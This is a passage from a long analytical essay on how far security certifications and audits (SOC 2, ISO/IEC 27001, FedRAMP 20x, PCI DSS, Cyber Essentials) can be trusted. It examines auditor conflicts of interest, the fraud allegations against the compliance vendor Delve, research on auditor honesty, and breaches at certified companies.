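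An incomplete list of leavers will also mislead a nightly script, just as it misleads a SOC 2 auditor.

Some indicators are also hard to measure. The word "reviewed" appears in 27 of the 46. One of them requires persistent review of executives' support for the provider's security goals, and a Class C provider needs two automated methods to verify it. The provider might use a script to count the security meetings in its executives' calendars, but that would just automate checkbox compliance.

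Automated checks may also miss design flaws. A script can confirm that encryption is on for every connection in an inventory, but it takes someone who understands the design to notice a connection missing from the inventory, or a server that decrypts data where it shouldn't. FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams of GCC High to answer questions like these. Several providers in the second pilot supplied clear pictures of their services without having to use the old diagram format, so 20x doesn't have to mean less information about design.

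The assessors are responsible for catching a badly chosen metric, and the provider still pays them. Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x Begins to Take Shape* raised concerns about ambiguity in the early draft rules, and assessors in the second pilot were still unsure how deeply and widely to test. Schellman says most providers are only "partially automated", so its assessors have to write detailed accounts of where the automation stops and whether the automated results are accurate. Agencies should read those accounts before the percentages.

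FedRAMP 20x will probably be a big improvement for checking access, configuration and logging, where computers record what happened. Agencies will still depend on someone's judgement for management and design.

### Two dozen employees

FedRAMP has few people to exercise that judgement. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut its staff and budget. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while it boasted of record numbers of authorizations. People who had worked there told ProPublica that the program was now little more than a rubber stamp for industry.

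GSA rejected the charge. It repeated its narrow account of FedRAMP's role and said that the program now has "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms".

The public record doesn't settle whether FedRAMP approves submissions without real scrutiny. FedRAMP left half of the first pilot's submissions unreviewed and threatened ten providers with revocation over an unanswered email, which it wouldn't have done if it were simply approving everyone. But the recaps of the two pilots don't give the number of refusals, which would be the most useful figure.

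FedRAMP may have too few staff for the workload. Reviewers had spent 480 hours on GCC High by 2023. If each of the nearly 100 products now in the 20x process took that long, the total would be about 48,000 hours, or a year's work for about 24 people, which is roughly FedRAMP's whole staff. Most products are much simpler than GCC High, and machine-readable evidence should save time. But FedRAMP wants to certify thousands of services, and it can't examine many of them in depth with a team this size. In April 2026 it was preparing to recruit cybersecurity staff on two-year terms.

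Some agencies still ask for the old evidence. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) told providers to be ready to supply an assessment report, data-flow diagrams, an inventory and vulnerability scans, as well as the status of their 20x indicators. A 20x provider may not have a separate assessment report, because FedRAMP no longer requires one and expects the provider to put the assessor's findings in its own Security Decision Record.

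## How to check the auditor

In all three schemes, the provider chooses and pays its own reviewer. This arrangement, known as auditee-pays, gives the reviewer a reason to be lenient. An auditor who reports many exceptions may lose next year's work to a less strict firm, and the hospital that relies on the report has no say because it isn't the auditor's client. A reviewer may also keep doubts out of the formal findings, as one former FedRAMP reviewer says happened with GCC High.

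Providers want different things from an audit, but the reports they get have the same format. A company worried about a breach may want an auditor who finds its weak spots, while one that needs a report to close a sale next month wants it fast, cheap and clean.

### What is meant to keep auditors honest

A SOC 2 auditor needs a state accounting licence, and the state board can revoke it if the auditor signs a false report. But boards usually act on complaints, and the people who read SOC 2 reports rarely see enough evidence to file one.

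The AICPA's rules require the auditor to be independent in fact and in appearance, though they allow the client to pay for the audit. An auditor can't take on management's job, for example by running a client's controls and then giving an opinion on them.

ISO certifiers and FedRAMP's assessors answer to the bodies that accredit or recognise them. For accounting firms, the nearest equivalent is peer review. About every three years, an accountant from another firm examines how the firm runs its practice, reads a selection of its files and gives it a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. The firm normally picks and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor, although the peer review program has to approve the reviewer and accept the report.

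Reputation probably restrains a large firm like Deloitte, which would lose far more from a scandal than it earns from one SOC 2 client. A small, new firm that sells only quick SOC 2 reports has less to lose. Bad work also won't hurt its reputation unless somebody notices, and a customer may never learn that an auditor skipped a test.

### The software company in the middle

Many start-ups now prepare for an audit with compliance-automation software from companies such as Vanta. The software connects to the start-up's cloud accounts, collects evidence, supplies template policies and shows which controls still need work. Many vendors also introduce customers to auditors. Used well, the software can improve an audit, because a setting it reads directly from a server is better evidence than a screenshot. The Journal of Accountancy (2026) acknowledged some efficiencies, but said that promises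 of "fast and easy" reports had raised doubts about credibility.

Referrals make the auditor's conflict of interest worse. An auditor who is strict with an ordinary client risks losing one fee, but if a software vendor sends the auditor 200 clients a year and promises them all a quick report, an auditor who takes longer could lose all 200. The vendor isn't an accounting firm, so neither the state boards nor peer reviewers supervise it.

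### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which sold compliance software and promised results in days. It joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In late December 2025, an anonymous email told a few hundred Delve customers that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public. The email also called the reports fraudulent. Kaushik, the chief executive, replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and assured customers that their reports were valid.

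In March 2026 one of those customers, who had compared notes with users at other companies, published an analysis of the files, *Delve*, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). The customer alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without checking. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2, and most of those audits were in the name of the firm Accorp.

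The most widely repeated figure is that 493 of the 494 reports contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. Some retellings overstate this. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, for instance, describes the 493 reports as near-identical, but DeepDelver got the number by searching for particular sentences. A shared sentence in the system description is fairly weak evidence of fraud, because companies that use the same software often adopt the same controls and describe them in the same words.

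The test results are much harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports had the same tests with the same results. In every one, the auditor had been unable to test four controls because the company had not had a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to its key staff. If each start-up had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so would be about two in a million. The sentence about security incidents was also missing the same verb in all 259 reports.

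Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion and test results, although the customer had not yet added a company description, a network diagram or a signature. A few contained company names like "sdf" and seem to have been trial runs of a script. One draft had an audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion.

DeepDelver also described how customers produced their evidence. Delve's form for recording a board meeting came with the minutes already written, leaving blanks for details such as the date of the next meeting. DeepDelver's company accepted the prewritten minutes for a meeting that never took place. It also kept quiet when Delve's software described security measures that didn't exist to a prospective customer. These admissions embarrass DeepDelver, which makes the account more believable, but they also mean that some customers knew their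 evidence was false.

### Delve's answers

Delve denied the allegations within days. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it doesn't issue reports, that customers may choose their own auditors, and that independent, licensed firms test the controls and write the final opinions. It called overlapping language normal and said that its auditors had supplied the report templates. It also said that the board minutes were "starting points only" and that customers were responsible for editing them.

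Delve then offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and engagement letters from auditors to show their own buyers. By early April, Kaushik was apologising to customers for the inconvenience. He wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and had halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He also accused the source of buying Delve's product under false pretences to steal its data, and called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots.

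How someone obtained a document doesn't affect whether it is genuine, and Delve has confirmed that the spreadsheet and draft reports were real. According to Delve's first statement, Delve provides a draft report for the customer to edit, and "next" the auditors test the controls, which partly matches DeepDelver's order of events. None of the three statements explains why the drafts contained test results before that testing.

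The main open question is what the auditors did afterwards. If they tested each company's controls and corrected the drafts, Delve's process was sloppy but the final reports could still be sound. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of one customer, Ziina, and found that only the auditor's signature had changed. The article says the same was true of the other companies, but it shows few comparisons. The auditors' working papers would largely settle the question, since an auditor who tested a sample of employees who had left should have a record of their names.

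Some of DeepDelver's other evidence is weaker. The article emphasizes that some audit firms advertised American offices but apparently worked from India. It matters if Delve told customers that those firms were based in the United States, but many competent auditors work in India.

### What followed

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory at the start of April 2026. Kocalar wrote that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a summary of TechCrunch's report. The investor Insight Partners deleted posts about its stake in Delve and later restored the main one. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, supposedly said that Y Combinator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Nobody has confirmed the message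 publicly, and it doesn't mention audits. By then Delve was also accused of passing off another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own, which it denies. Its exit from Y Combinator therefore isn't much evidence either way about the reports.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the Delve customers that announced a move to a competitor. According to bsykes in *The Delve Scandal*, Lovable said it had switched to Vanta in late 2025 and that an independent firm, Prescient Assurance, had audited it. DeepDelver agrees that Prescient wrote its own tests for Lovable, but says the report still contained Delve's stock system description and board minutes. If so, template evidence can get past an auditor who does real work, especially one who sees only a few of the vendor's customers.

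At least one lawsuit names Delve. In late March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software whose maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate through Delve. The recruiting company Mercor was one of the victims, and it was sued by people whose data it held. According to ComplianceHub, two of them, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, filed an amended complaint against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker in a federal court in Texas on 5 April. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports, which matches DeepDelver's count. A Business Insider article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle confirms that one of the Mercor suits names Delve. Hausfeld, the law firm that published *Mercor Data Breach*, filed another class action in California on 21 April. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, says this suit also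 names Delve, but WeMoral is a weak source for a legal claim.

The plaintiffs will have to connect the audits to their losses. The attackers got in with stolen publishing credentials, which might have happened to a company with an excellent auditor, and Mercor wasn't a Delve customer. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Delve also handled the certifications of Context AI, which disclosed an incident in April. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers, so a few incidents would be unsurprising even if every audit had been perfect.

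As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. The leak, the prewritten minutes and the break with Y Combinator are established. The claims that auditors signed without testing and that Delve meant to deceive anyone are still allegations.

### The AICPA's response

The AICPA was worried about software vendors before the Delve story broke. Its *Journal of Accountancy* ran an article in February 2026 on promises of "fast and easy" reports, and another in April on the ethical risks of working with tool providers. In the journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, said, "Some firms are leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms."

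In May the AICPA warned peer reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file per firm often isn't enough. It told them to ask how the firm uses software platforms, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the answers are worrying, reviewers might select about five SOC 2 engagements led by different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier years, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests. If the comparison shows that the firm isn't following professional standards, reviewers will probably class the engagements as "nonconforming". The firm is then more likely to receive a poor peer-review report and may have to let an outsider check its finished work.

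AICPA staff also planned to start contacting the people leading upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work on 1 June. In some cases, an expert checks the peer reviewer's conclusions. The AICPA calls this "enhanced oversight".

### Whether peer review can catch a rubber stamp

Comparing five reports should easily expose a firm that copies everything. If 493 of a firm's 494 reports share a sentence, there is a 99% chance that five chosen at random will all contain it. The reviewer would still have to distinguish harmless template language from copied judgement, which is presumably why the AICPA points to risk assessments and sample sizes.

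A firm that cuts corners for only some clients is much harder to catch. If it copies its tests in one engagement out of ten, five random files have a 41% chance of including at least one copy, but only an 8% chance of including at least two, which the reviewer needs to see the match. If half of the engagements are copies, the chance of including at least two rises to 81%. A reviewer can improve these odds by choosing files from clients of the same software vendor.

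Peer reviewers also work mainly from the auditor's files. They can see that an auditor collected board minutes, but they don't ask the directors whether the board met. Reviewers would notice five identical sets of minutes but might not detect fakes if a chatbot had written each set differently. The AICPA's comparison may have the same weakness, because it is designed to catch copying and software can now reword a false report for every client at almost no cost.

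Peer review can also come too late. It happens about every three years, and Delve went from its founding to more than 1,700 customers in roughly that time. An audit firm could sign hundreds of bad reports before its next review, and a poor result wouldn't automatically withdraw the reports that buyers already hold.

The 2026 guidance is still a clear improvement, because a reviewer who reads only one file can't detect copying. The AICPA could go further and have someone repeat a few of the auditor's tests at the client. Researchers have tried something similar with pollution auditors in India.

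### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. As in cloud security, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

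The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so an auditor had nothing to gain from favoring a plant. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

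Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true share was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

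The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

The size of the effect may not carry over to cloud audits. Gujarat's auditors reported a number that a second team could measure again at the same chimney. Some SOC 2 tests can be repeated in the same way, because another auditor could take the same 27 leavers and check when each account closed. Others depend on judgement, such as whether a company's risk assessment was good enough, and two honest auditors might disagree. Nobody has published a similar comparison of SOC 2 reports with the actual state of the controls, so there is no basis for assuming cloud auditors are as unreliable as Gujarat's were.

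Someone would also have to run the central pool. FedRAMP could, because it already decides which assessors to recognise and which services to certify. Nobody has that power in SOC 2, but a group of large customers could agree to accept reports only from auditors whose work they had rechecked at random. Rechecking seems the easiest part to copy, because it leaves the provider free to choose its auditor.

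### A flawed shop for the card industry's scanners

Online shops that accept payment cards must meet a security standard called PCI DSS, and many must pass regular scans by an approved company, which the shop selects and pays. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested the scanning companies by building a shop with 35 vulnerabilities that the researchers could switch on or off, so they knew what a good scanner should have found.

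The researchers submitted the shop to six scanners. None fully followed the card industry's scanning guidelines, and shops with major vulnerabilities could still get certified. The researchers also checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own simple tool and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them.

The scanning companies may have missed flaws because they were lenient to please their customers, or because they were poor at finding flaws. The researchers didn't vary who paid, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The failure rates are also weak evidence about the accountants who do SOC 2 audits, because a scanner is a program that examines a public website from outside, while a SOC 2 auditor interviews staff and reads internal records.

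The method could still be useful for SOC 2. Running a fake company through a whole audit period would be expensive, but a real provider could agree to plant a few faults, such as three former employees' accounts left open in a test system, and see whether the auditor reports them. A sample might miss three accounts by chance, so one failure wouldn't prove much, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if the same auditor missed planted faults at ten companies.

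### Checks a buyer can make

The hospital can't run experiments on every auditor, but most of the following checks take less than an hour.

**Licence.** The firm's name is under the opinion. The hospital can look it up with the state board of accountancy or on CPAverify, a free database that covers most states, to confirm that the firm itself, and not only one of its employees, has an active licence. A licence number that belongs to another firm is a serious warning. The term "AICPA-accredited", which Delve used when it offered repeat audits, isn't evidence of a licence, because states license accounting firms and the AICPA doesn't accredit them for SOC 2.

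**Latest peer review.** The AICPA publishes some firms' peer-review reports, and any firm can send its own. The hospital should read the date, the rating and any deficiencies, and ask whether the reviewer looked at SOC 2 work. A pass from 2024 predates the new guidance. A young firm may not have had a review yet. That isn't misconduct, but it leaves the hospital with less evidence.

The provider can say when it hired the auditor, when testing took place and when the auditor signed the report. A Type 2 report on three months of controls takes at least three months from the day those controls start, so a company that bought its first compliance software in March and shows a Type 2 report in April needs to explain how. A low price can also be a warning sign. DeepDelver's company paid $6,000 for a package that included SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a penetration test, after a first quote of $15,000 for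 SOC 2. ComplianceHub suggests serious scrutiny of any bundle of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and HIPAA (the US health-privacy law) that costs under $15,000 and takes less than 60 days. That threshold is one blogger's rule of thumb, but the reasoning is sound because such a small fee pays for very few hours of an accountant's time.

A hospital group probably has dozens of SOC 2 reports on file, and some may come from the same auditor. Staff can search them for a few distinctive sentences. Identical control names mean little, but identical test results are a stronger warning sign, especially if they give the same odd reason for not testing a control. They can also check, within a single report, that each result fits its control and that the tests cover every category claimed. In the Delve files, one control was having cyber insurance, but the auditor reported that it couldn't test this because there had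 been no cyber incidents. Many of the reports also claimed to cover all five SOC 2 categories, when the auditor's tests covered only security.

**Too few exceptions.** If an auditor tests 50 controls and each has a 98% chance of passing, about 36% of reports will have no exceptions, so one clean report isn't unusual. But ten in a row from the same auditor would happen only about once in 25,000 times. This assumes that the controls fail independently, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but a long run of clean reports should still make a buyer suspicious. When DeepDelver's company doubted that its evidence would pass an audit, Delve reportedly reassured the company that Delve had never failed one.

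If any of these checks raises doubts, the hospital can ask for a call with the auditor and the provider. It can ask who carried out the tests, whether the auditor took any evidence directly from the provider's systems, and what share of the audit firm's SOC 2 clients come from one software vendor. The hospital could also pick one control that matters for patient records and ask the provider for evidence of it, such as a list of employees who left last quarter and the time each account was closed. A provider that actually operates the control should be able to produce that within a few days.

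## How much a certificate says about the risk of a breach

Even after the hospital has checked the auditor and found nothing wrong, it still has to decide how much a genuine SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate should lower its estimate of the risk of a breach. That depends on what the reviewer tested and on which suppliers seek a review.

### When a certificate is informative

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price drops again, a process economists call adverse selection. A cloud provider that spends heavily on security is like the seller of a good car, because customers can't see the security they would be paying for.

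In 1973, Michael Spence described how good sellers can set themselves apart with a signal, provided that bad sellers find it harder or more expensive to send. He used education as an example. If able people find a degree easier to earn, employers learn something from it even if the courses were useless. Similarly, a company that already closes departing employees' accounts on time mostly has to collect proof for its auditor, while a badly run company has to fix the process first, unless it can find an auditor who won't check.

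A certificate is evidence that a supplier is well run only if well-run suppliers are more likely to hold one than badly run suppliers. In a hypothetical market of 100 suppliers, 60 are well run. Early on, 60% of the well-run suppliers (36) and 10% of the badly run ones (4) hold a certificate. Of the 40 certified suppliers, 36 are well run, so a certificate raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that a supplier is well run from 60% to 90%.

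Then big customers start to demand the certificate, and software and cheap audits make it easier to get. Now 90% of the well-run suppliers (54) and 70% of the badly run ones (28) hold it. A certificate raises the estimated chance that a supplier is well run only to 54 out of 82, or about 66%. Lacking a certificate is now a worse sign than before, because only six of the 18 uncertified suppliers are well run.

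Suppose a well-run supplier has a 2% chance of a breach each year and a badly run one has a 6% chance.

| What the buyer knows | Chance the supplier is well run | Yearly chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 3.6% |
| Certified, early market | 90% | 2.4% |
| Uncertified, early market | 40% | 4.4% |
| Certified, later market | 66% | 3.4% |
| Uncertified, later market | 33% | 4.7% |

Even when few suppliers hold the certificate, it cuts the estimated risk by only a third, and when many do, it hardly changes the estimate. Buyers in the later market can recover some of the lost information by reading the report. Suppose 80% of the good certified suppliers, but only 40% of the bad ones, have a report that covers the service on sale and shows no serious exceptions. Finding such a report raises the estimated chance that a certified supplier is good from 66% to 79%.

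### A seal that bad websites were more likely to have

A certificate can also be a bad sign if bad suppliers are keener than good ones to get it. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged them up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on the sites' own descriptions of their practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites with and without the seal. Edelman judged the sites using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up for mailing lists with single-use addresses and counted the junk mail, and installed downloads on test computers to look for spyware.

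SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy (50 of 924), more than twice the 2.5% rate among uncertified sites. The gap shrank but remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which he did to test whether certified sites did worse because they tended to be more complex and so had more ways to fail.

A competing seal from BBBOnLine, which checked applicants more closely, seemed to do better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287, but the evidence is weak. At the rate for uncertified sites, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among the complex sites, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not statistically significant. BBBOnLine also certified few sites, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones.

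TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's finding, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still be worse than the average site that never applied. A stronger objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict the adware or the volume of email that SiteAdvisor measured. Edelman argued that ordinary users cared about these things because they took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

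Edelman argues that sites keep paying for a seal like this because some users learn slowly or never learn, so the good reputation of the first members helps later, worse ones. TRUSTe's membership lists fit that explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and had to assume that sites hadn't changed.

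A hospital's security staff should be harder to fool than someone signing up for a free screensaver, and a SOC 2 report gives them far more to read than a logo does. But a purchasing department that only checks whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report is acting like the slow learners Edelman describes.

### Why companies with more security report more attacks

A simple comparison of breaches at certified and uncertified companies could be misleading, because a breach often makes a company invest in security. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organisations over several years, found that those harmed by an incident were more likely to improve their adherence to a set of five basic controls afterwards. Minor incidents had no clear effect. The best-protected companies might therefore have the worst breach histories. Attackers also prefer large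 companies with valuable data, and those companies buy more security.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues ran into this timing problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which uses a compulsory survey of Israeli businesses. At first, their figures linked more security precautions to more incidents. To get around the problem, they looked at whether firms said they had implemented a government cyber defence guide from June 2017. The survey covered incidents from 2019 onwards, so a firm that had followed the guide had probably put its precautions in place before those incidents.

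Of the 993 firms that knew about the guide, 384 had implemented it fully. These firms had slightly more precautions than the others (15.8 out of 20, compared with 14.7), and a smaller share had dealt with an incident (42%, compared with 49%). The researchers estimated the effect of precautions using only the differences in precautions associated with following the guide, adjusting for factors such as firm size and use of cloud services. They estimated that, for the firms most at risk, adopting all six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

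The six controls probably don't account for the full 38 percentage points. A firm that works through a guide of more than 140 pages is likely to be careful in other ways too, and the method can't fully separate the effect of that care from the effect of the controls. The survey also counted attacks that firms fended off, so these aren't breach rates. Still, the study is decent evidence that basic controls help, which has to be true for a certificate that checks them to be useful.

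### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

The most impressive figures for a certificate come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme covering firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and software updates. At the basic level, a company assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) repeats a finding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In a speech when the evaluation came out (*Cyber Essentials 10 years on*), a UK minister gave a figure of 92%, citing more recent insurance data, and said the government could now "prove" the scheme worked.

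Fewer claims don't prove that. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations were certified, out of more than five million that could be. Companies that volunteer for a scheme so few others join are probably more careful than average to begin with. The insurance may also bias the comparison. Small certified companies get £25,000 of cover free with the certificate, whereas the uncertified ones presumably had to buy theirs, and a company that expects to make a claim has more reason to buy insurance. The evaluation also gives the percentage but not the number of claims behind it.

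The certificate predicts fewer claims whether certification made suppliers safer or safer suppliers chose to get certified, so the difference matters little to a buyer. It matters to the government, because forcing careless companies to get certified will reduce breaches only if certification changes what they do. It also matters to buyers once they make the certificate compulsory. In Pye Tait's survey of 606 current and former holders, 35% gave a requirement in government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. As more companies join for that reason, how well the certificate predicts claims will depend less on which companies volunteer and more on how well the certifiers check them.

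Holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme, which would mean certification changed little. But Pye Tait Consulting suspected they were overconfident, because some of the same companies said in interviews that getting certified had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

The minister also said that organisations have fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require those suppliers to be certified, but the evaluation offers little support for this. Only 8% of the users who answered had noticed a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, while 35% had not and 57% found it too hard to tell. A company may not know how many incidents its suppliers had, so the answers aren't strong evidence against the scheme either.

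The survey included 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five groups of basic controls. With so few organisations, the true share could easily be 30% or 55%. But the finding makes sense, since ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company choose its own controls and scope. A buyer such as the hospital therefore has reason to ask about firewalls and updates even when a supplier has the more elaborate certificate.

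### Financial audits as a predictor

Listed companies in the United States provide a larger set of audits to compare with breaches. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an outside auditor examines their controls over financial reporting, and under section 302 managers give their own assessment. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) matched these audits and assessments with 213 reported breaches at 184 companies over about a decade.

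In Westland's model, a bad opinion from the auditor was associated with about 8.5% more breaches, and a good assessment by managers with 2.9% fewer. The auditors' opinions contained about three times as much information as the managers' assessments, which supports paying for an outside review. But the effect is small. If 8.5% is a relative increase, a company's chance of a breach would rise from 2% to about 2.2%.

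The results also varied by type of breach. Auditors had given a bad opinion in every case of card fraud (at most 12) and in about a third of breaches by insiders. They had judged controls effective in 88% of the cases involving a lost or stolen portable device, and their opinions did a poor job of identifying companies vulnerable to hacking. One would expect this from an audit of the accounts, which, like SAS 70, doesn't examine security directly. SOC 2 auditors do, so their opinions could well predict hacking better.

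Companies also hide breaches. Westland cites industry estimates that only 3% to 30% become public. If companies with good controls are better at noticing and reporting breaches, the true effect could be larger than 8.5%.

### The missing study of SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

No published study appears to compare breach rates between holders of SOC 2 reports or ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and a sound comparison group. A researcher would need to know who held each document, from what date and for which services, and find similar companies without one. SOC 2 has no public register, so Schoenfeld had to collect the reports of large American companies by hand for *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*.

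Schoenfeld found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies had a SOC audit of some kind, and that companies managing data for other businesses were the most likely to get one. Those companies are also attractive targets for thieves, so a higher breach rate among audited companies wouldn't mean that the audits caused the breaches.

Research on ISO/IEC 27001 and breach risk is limited. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard, which found that certification had mixed effects on technical security at Norwegian electricity-grid operators. Pandey's student thesis compares certified and uncertified organisations among 40 major breaches. This comparison can show what went wrong in each group, but it can't give a breach rate because it leaves out every organisation that had no breach.

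Sellers of certification have made the same mistake in their own favour. PECB, a company that certifies organisations, published *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*, whose title states the supposed finding. If 5% of all large companies had a certificate and it made no difference to security, a list of 20 breached companies would still contain no certificate holder about 36% of the time.

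The hospital therefore has no measured figure for how much a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lowers the risk of a breach. It can reason as in the invented market at the start of this section, but nobody knows the real percentages to use.

### Three breaches at companies that had passed

One breach at a certified company is weak evidence that the certificate was worthless, though news of a breach usually brings that complaint. If 1,000 certified suppliers each had the 2.4% risk from the early market, about 24 would have a breach every year. It is more useful to ask whether the control that failed was in scope, whether anyone tested it, and whether it passed.

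Auditors certified Target, the American retailer, under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, in September 2013. In November attackers began stealing its customers' card details. They had got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and moved across Target's network to the tills, which were within the scope of the certification. The contractor's way in was easier to overlook. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) audited a later version of the standard in *Compliance Cautions* and pointed out that its safeguards apply only to the part of the network that holds card data. A company could have no security elsewhere and still pass, which would give attackers a place to start. Target was supposed to keep the card data separate from the rest of its network, so either the assessors missed a weak barrier or the barrier changed in the two months after they left.

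The credit bureau Equifax reportedly held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in 2017, when attackers stole data on about 147 million people. They got in through a website for disputing errors in credit records, using a flaw in a program called Apache Struts. A fix had been available since March, and Equifax's own rule was to install critical fixes within 48 hours, but nobody had installed this one. An auditor who only read the rule would have been satisfied. Senate investigators later reported that an internal audit in 2015 had found more than 8,500 known flaws that Equifax had left open for over 90 days. ISO/IEC 27001 requires companies to correct the problems their audits find, and Equifax fell short on this. The certifier should have pursued the backlog if the website was within the certificate's scope; otherwise, the certificate gave customers no information about the website's security.

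The third case is Instructure, whose Canvas software runs courses at many American universities. In May 2026 it confirmed a breach that reportedly affected about 275 million students, teachers and staff. A group called ShinyHunters claimed to have taken 3.65 terabytes of data, including private messages. Instructure had both a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but outsiders can't tell from those two facts whether an auditor had tested the control that failed. A university with a copy of the SOC 2 report can check whether the system the attackers entered was in scope, and how the auditor tested the control that should have stopped them.

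Target and Equifax each had a rule that should have helped, but either the scope of the review was too narrow or the company didn't follow its rule well enough. Before signing, a buyer can check for both problems by tracing where its own data goes outside that scope and asking how long the oldest unfixed serious flaw has been open.

### The case against checkbox compliance

Some security specialists think an audit can leave a company less secure than it would have been without one. They argue that a security team has limited hours and customers see the audit result, so a sensible manager will put those hours into whatever the auditor checks, even if attackers are targeting something else. Standards take years to revise, so some of that work goes into outdated defences. Auditors also ask for documents, so the company hires people who are good at producing them.

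The best evidence for the critique comes from Stevens and colleagues. Six researchers read American standards for federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid line by line, and asked what could go wrong at a company that followed each one exactly. They found 148 problems and showed 49 of them, chosen to include most of the worst, to four experts who worked with the standards. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought another ten plausible and rejected three.

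Some of the problems were gaps in the requirements. The tax-data standard told staff to restore systems from backups after an attack, but not to check first that the attacker hadn't tampered with the backups. It required an inventory of devices, but nobody had to compare it with the list of devices the organisation had bought, so an intruder's computer could be recorded as legitimate. The standard also required a review of access rules after any "significant change", without defining the term or requiring the reviewer to know anything about security.

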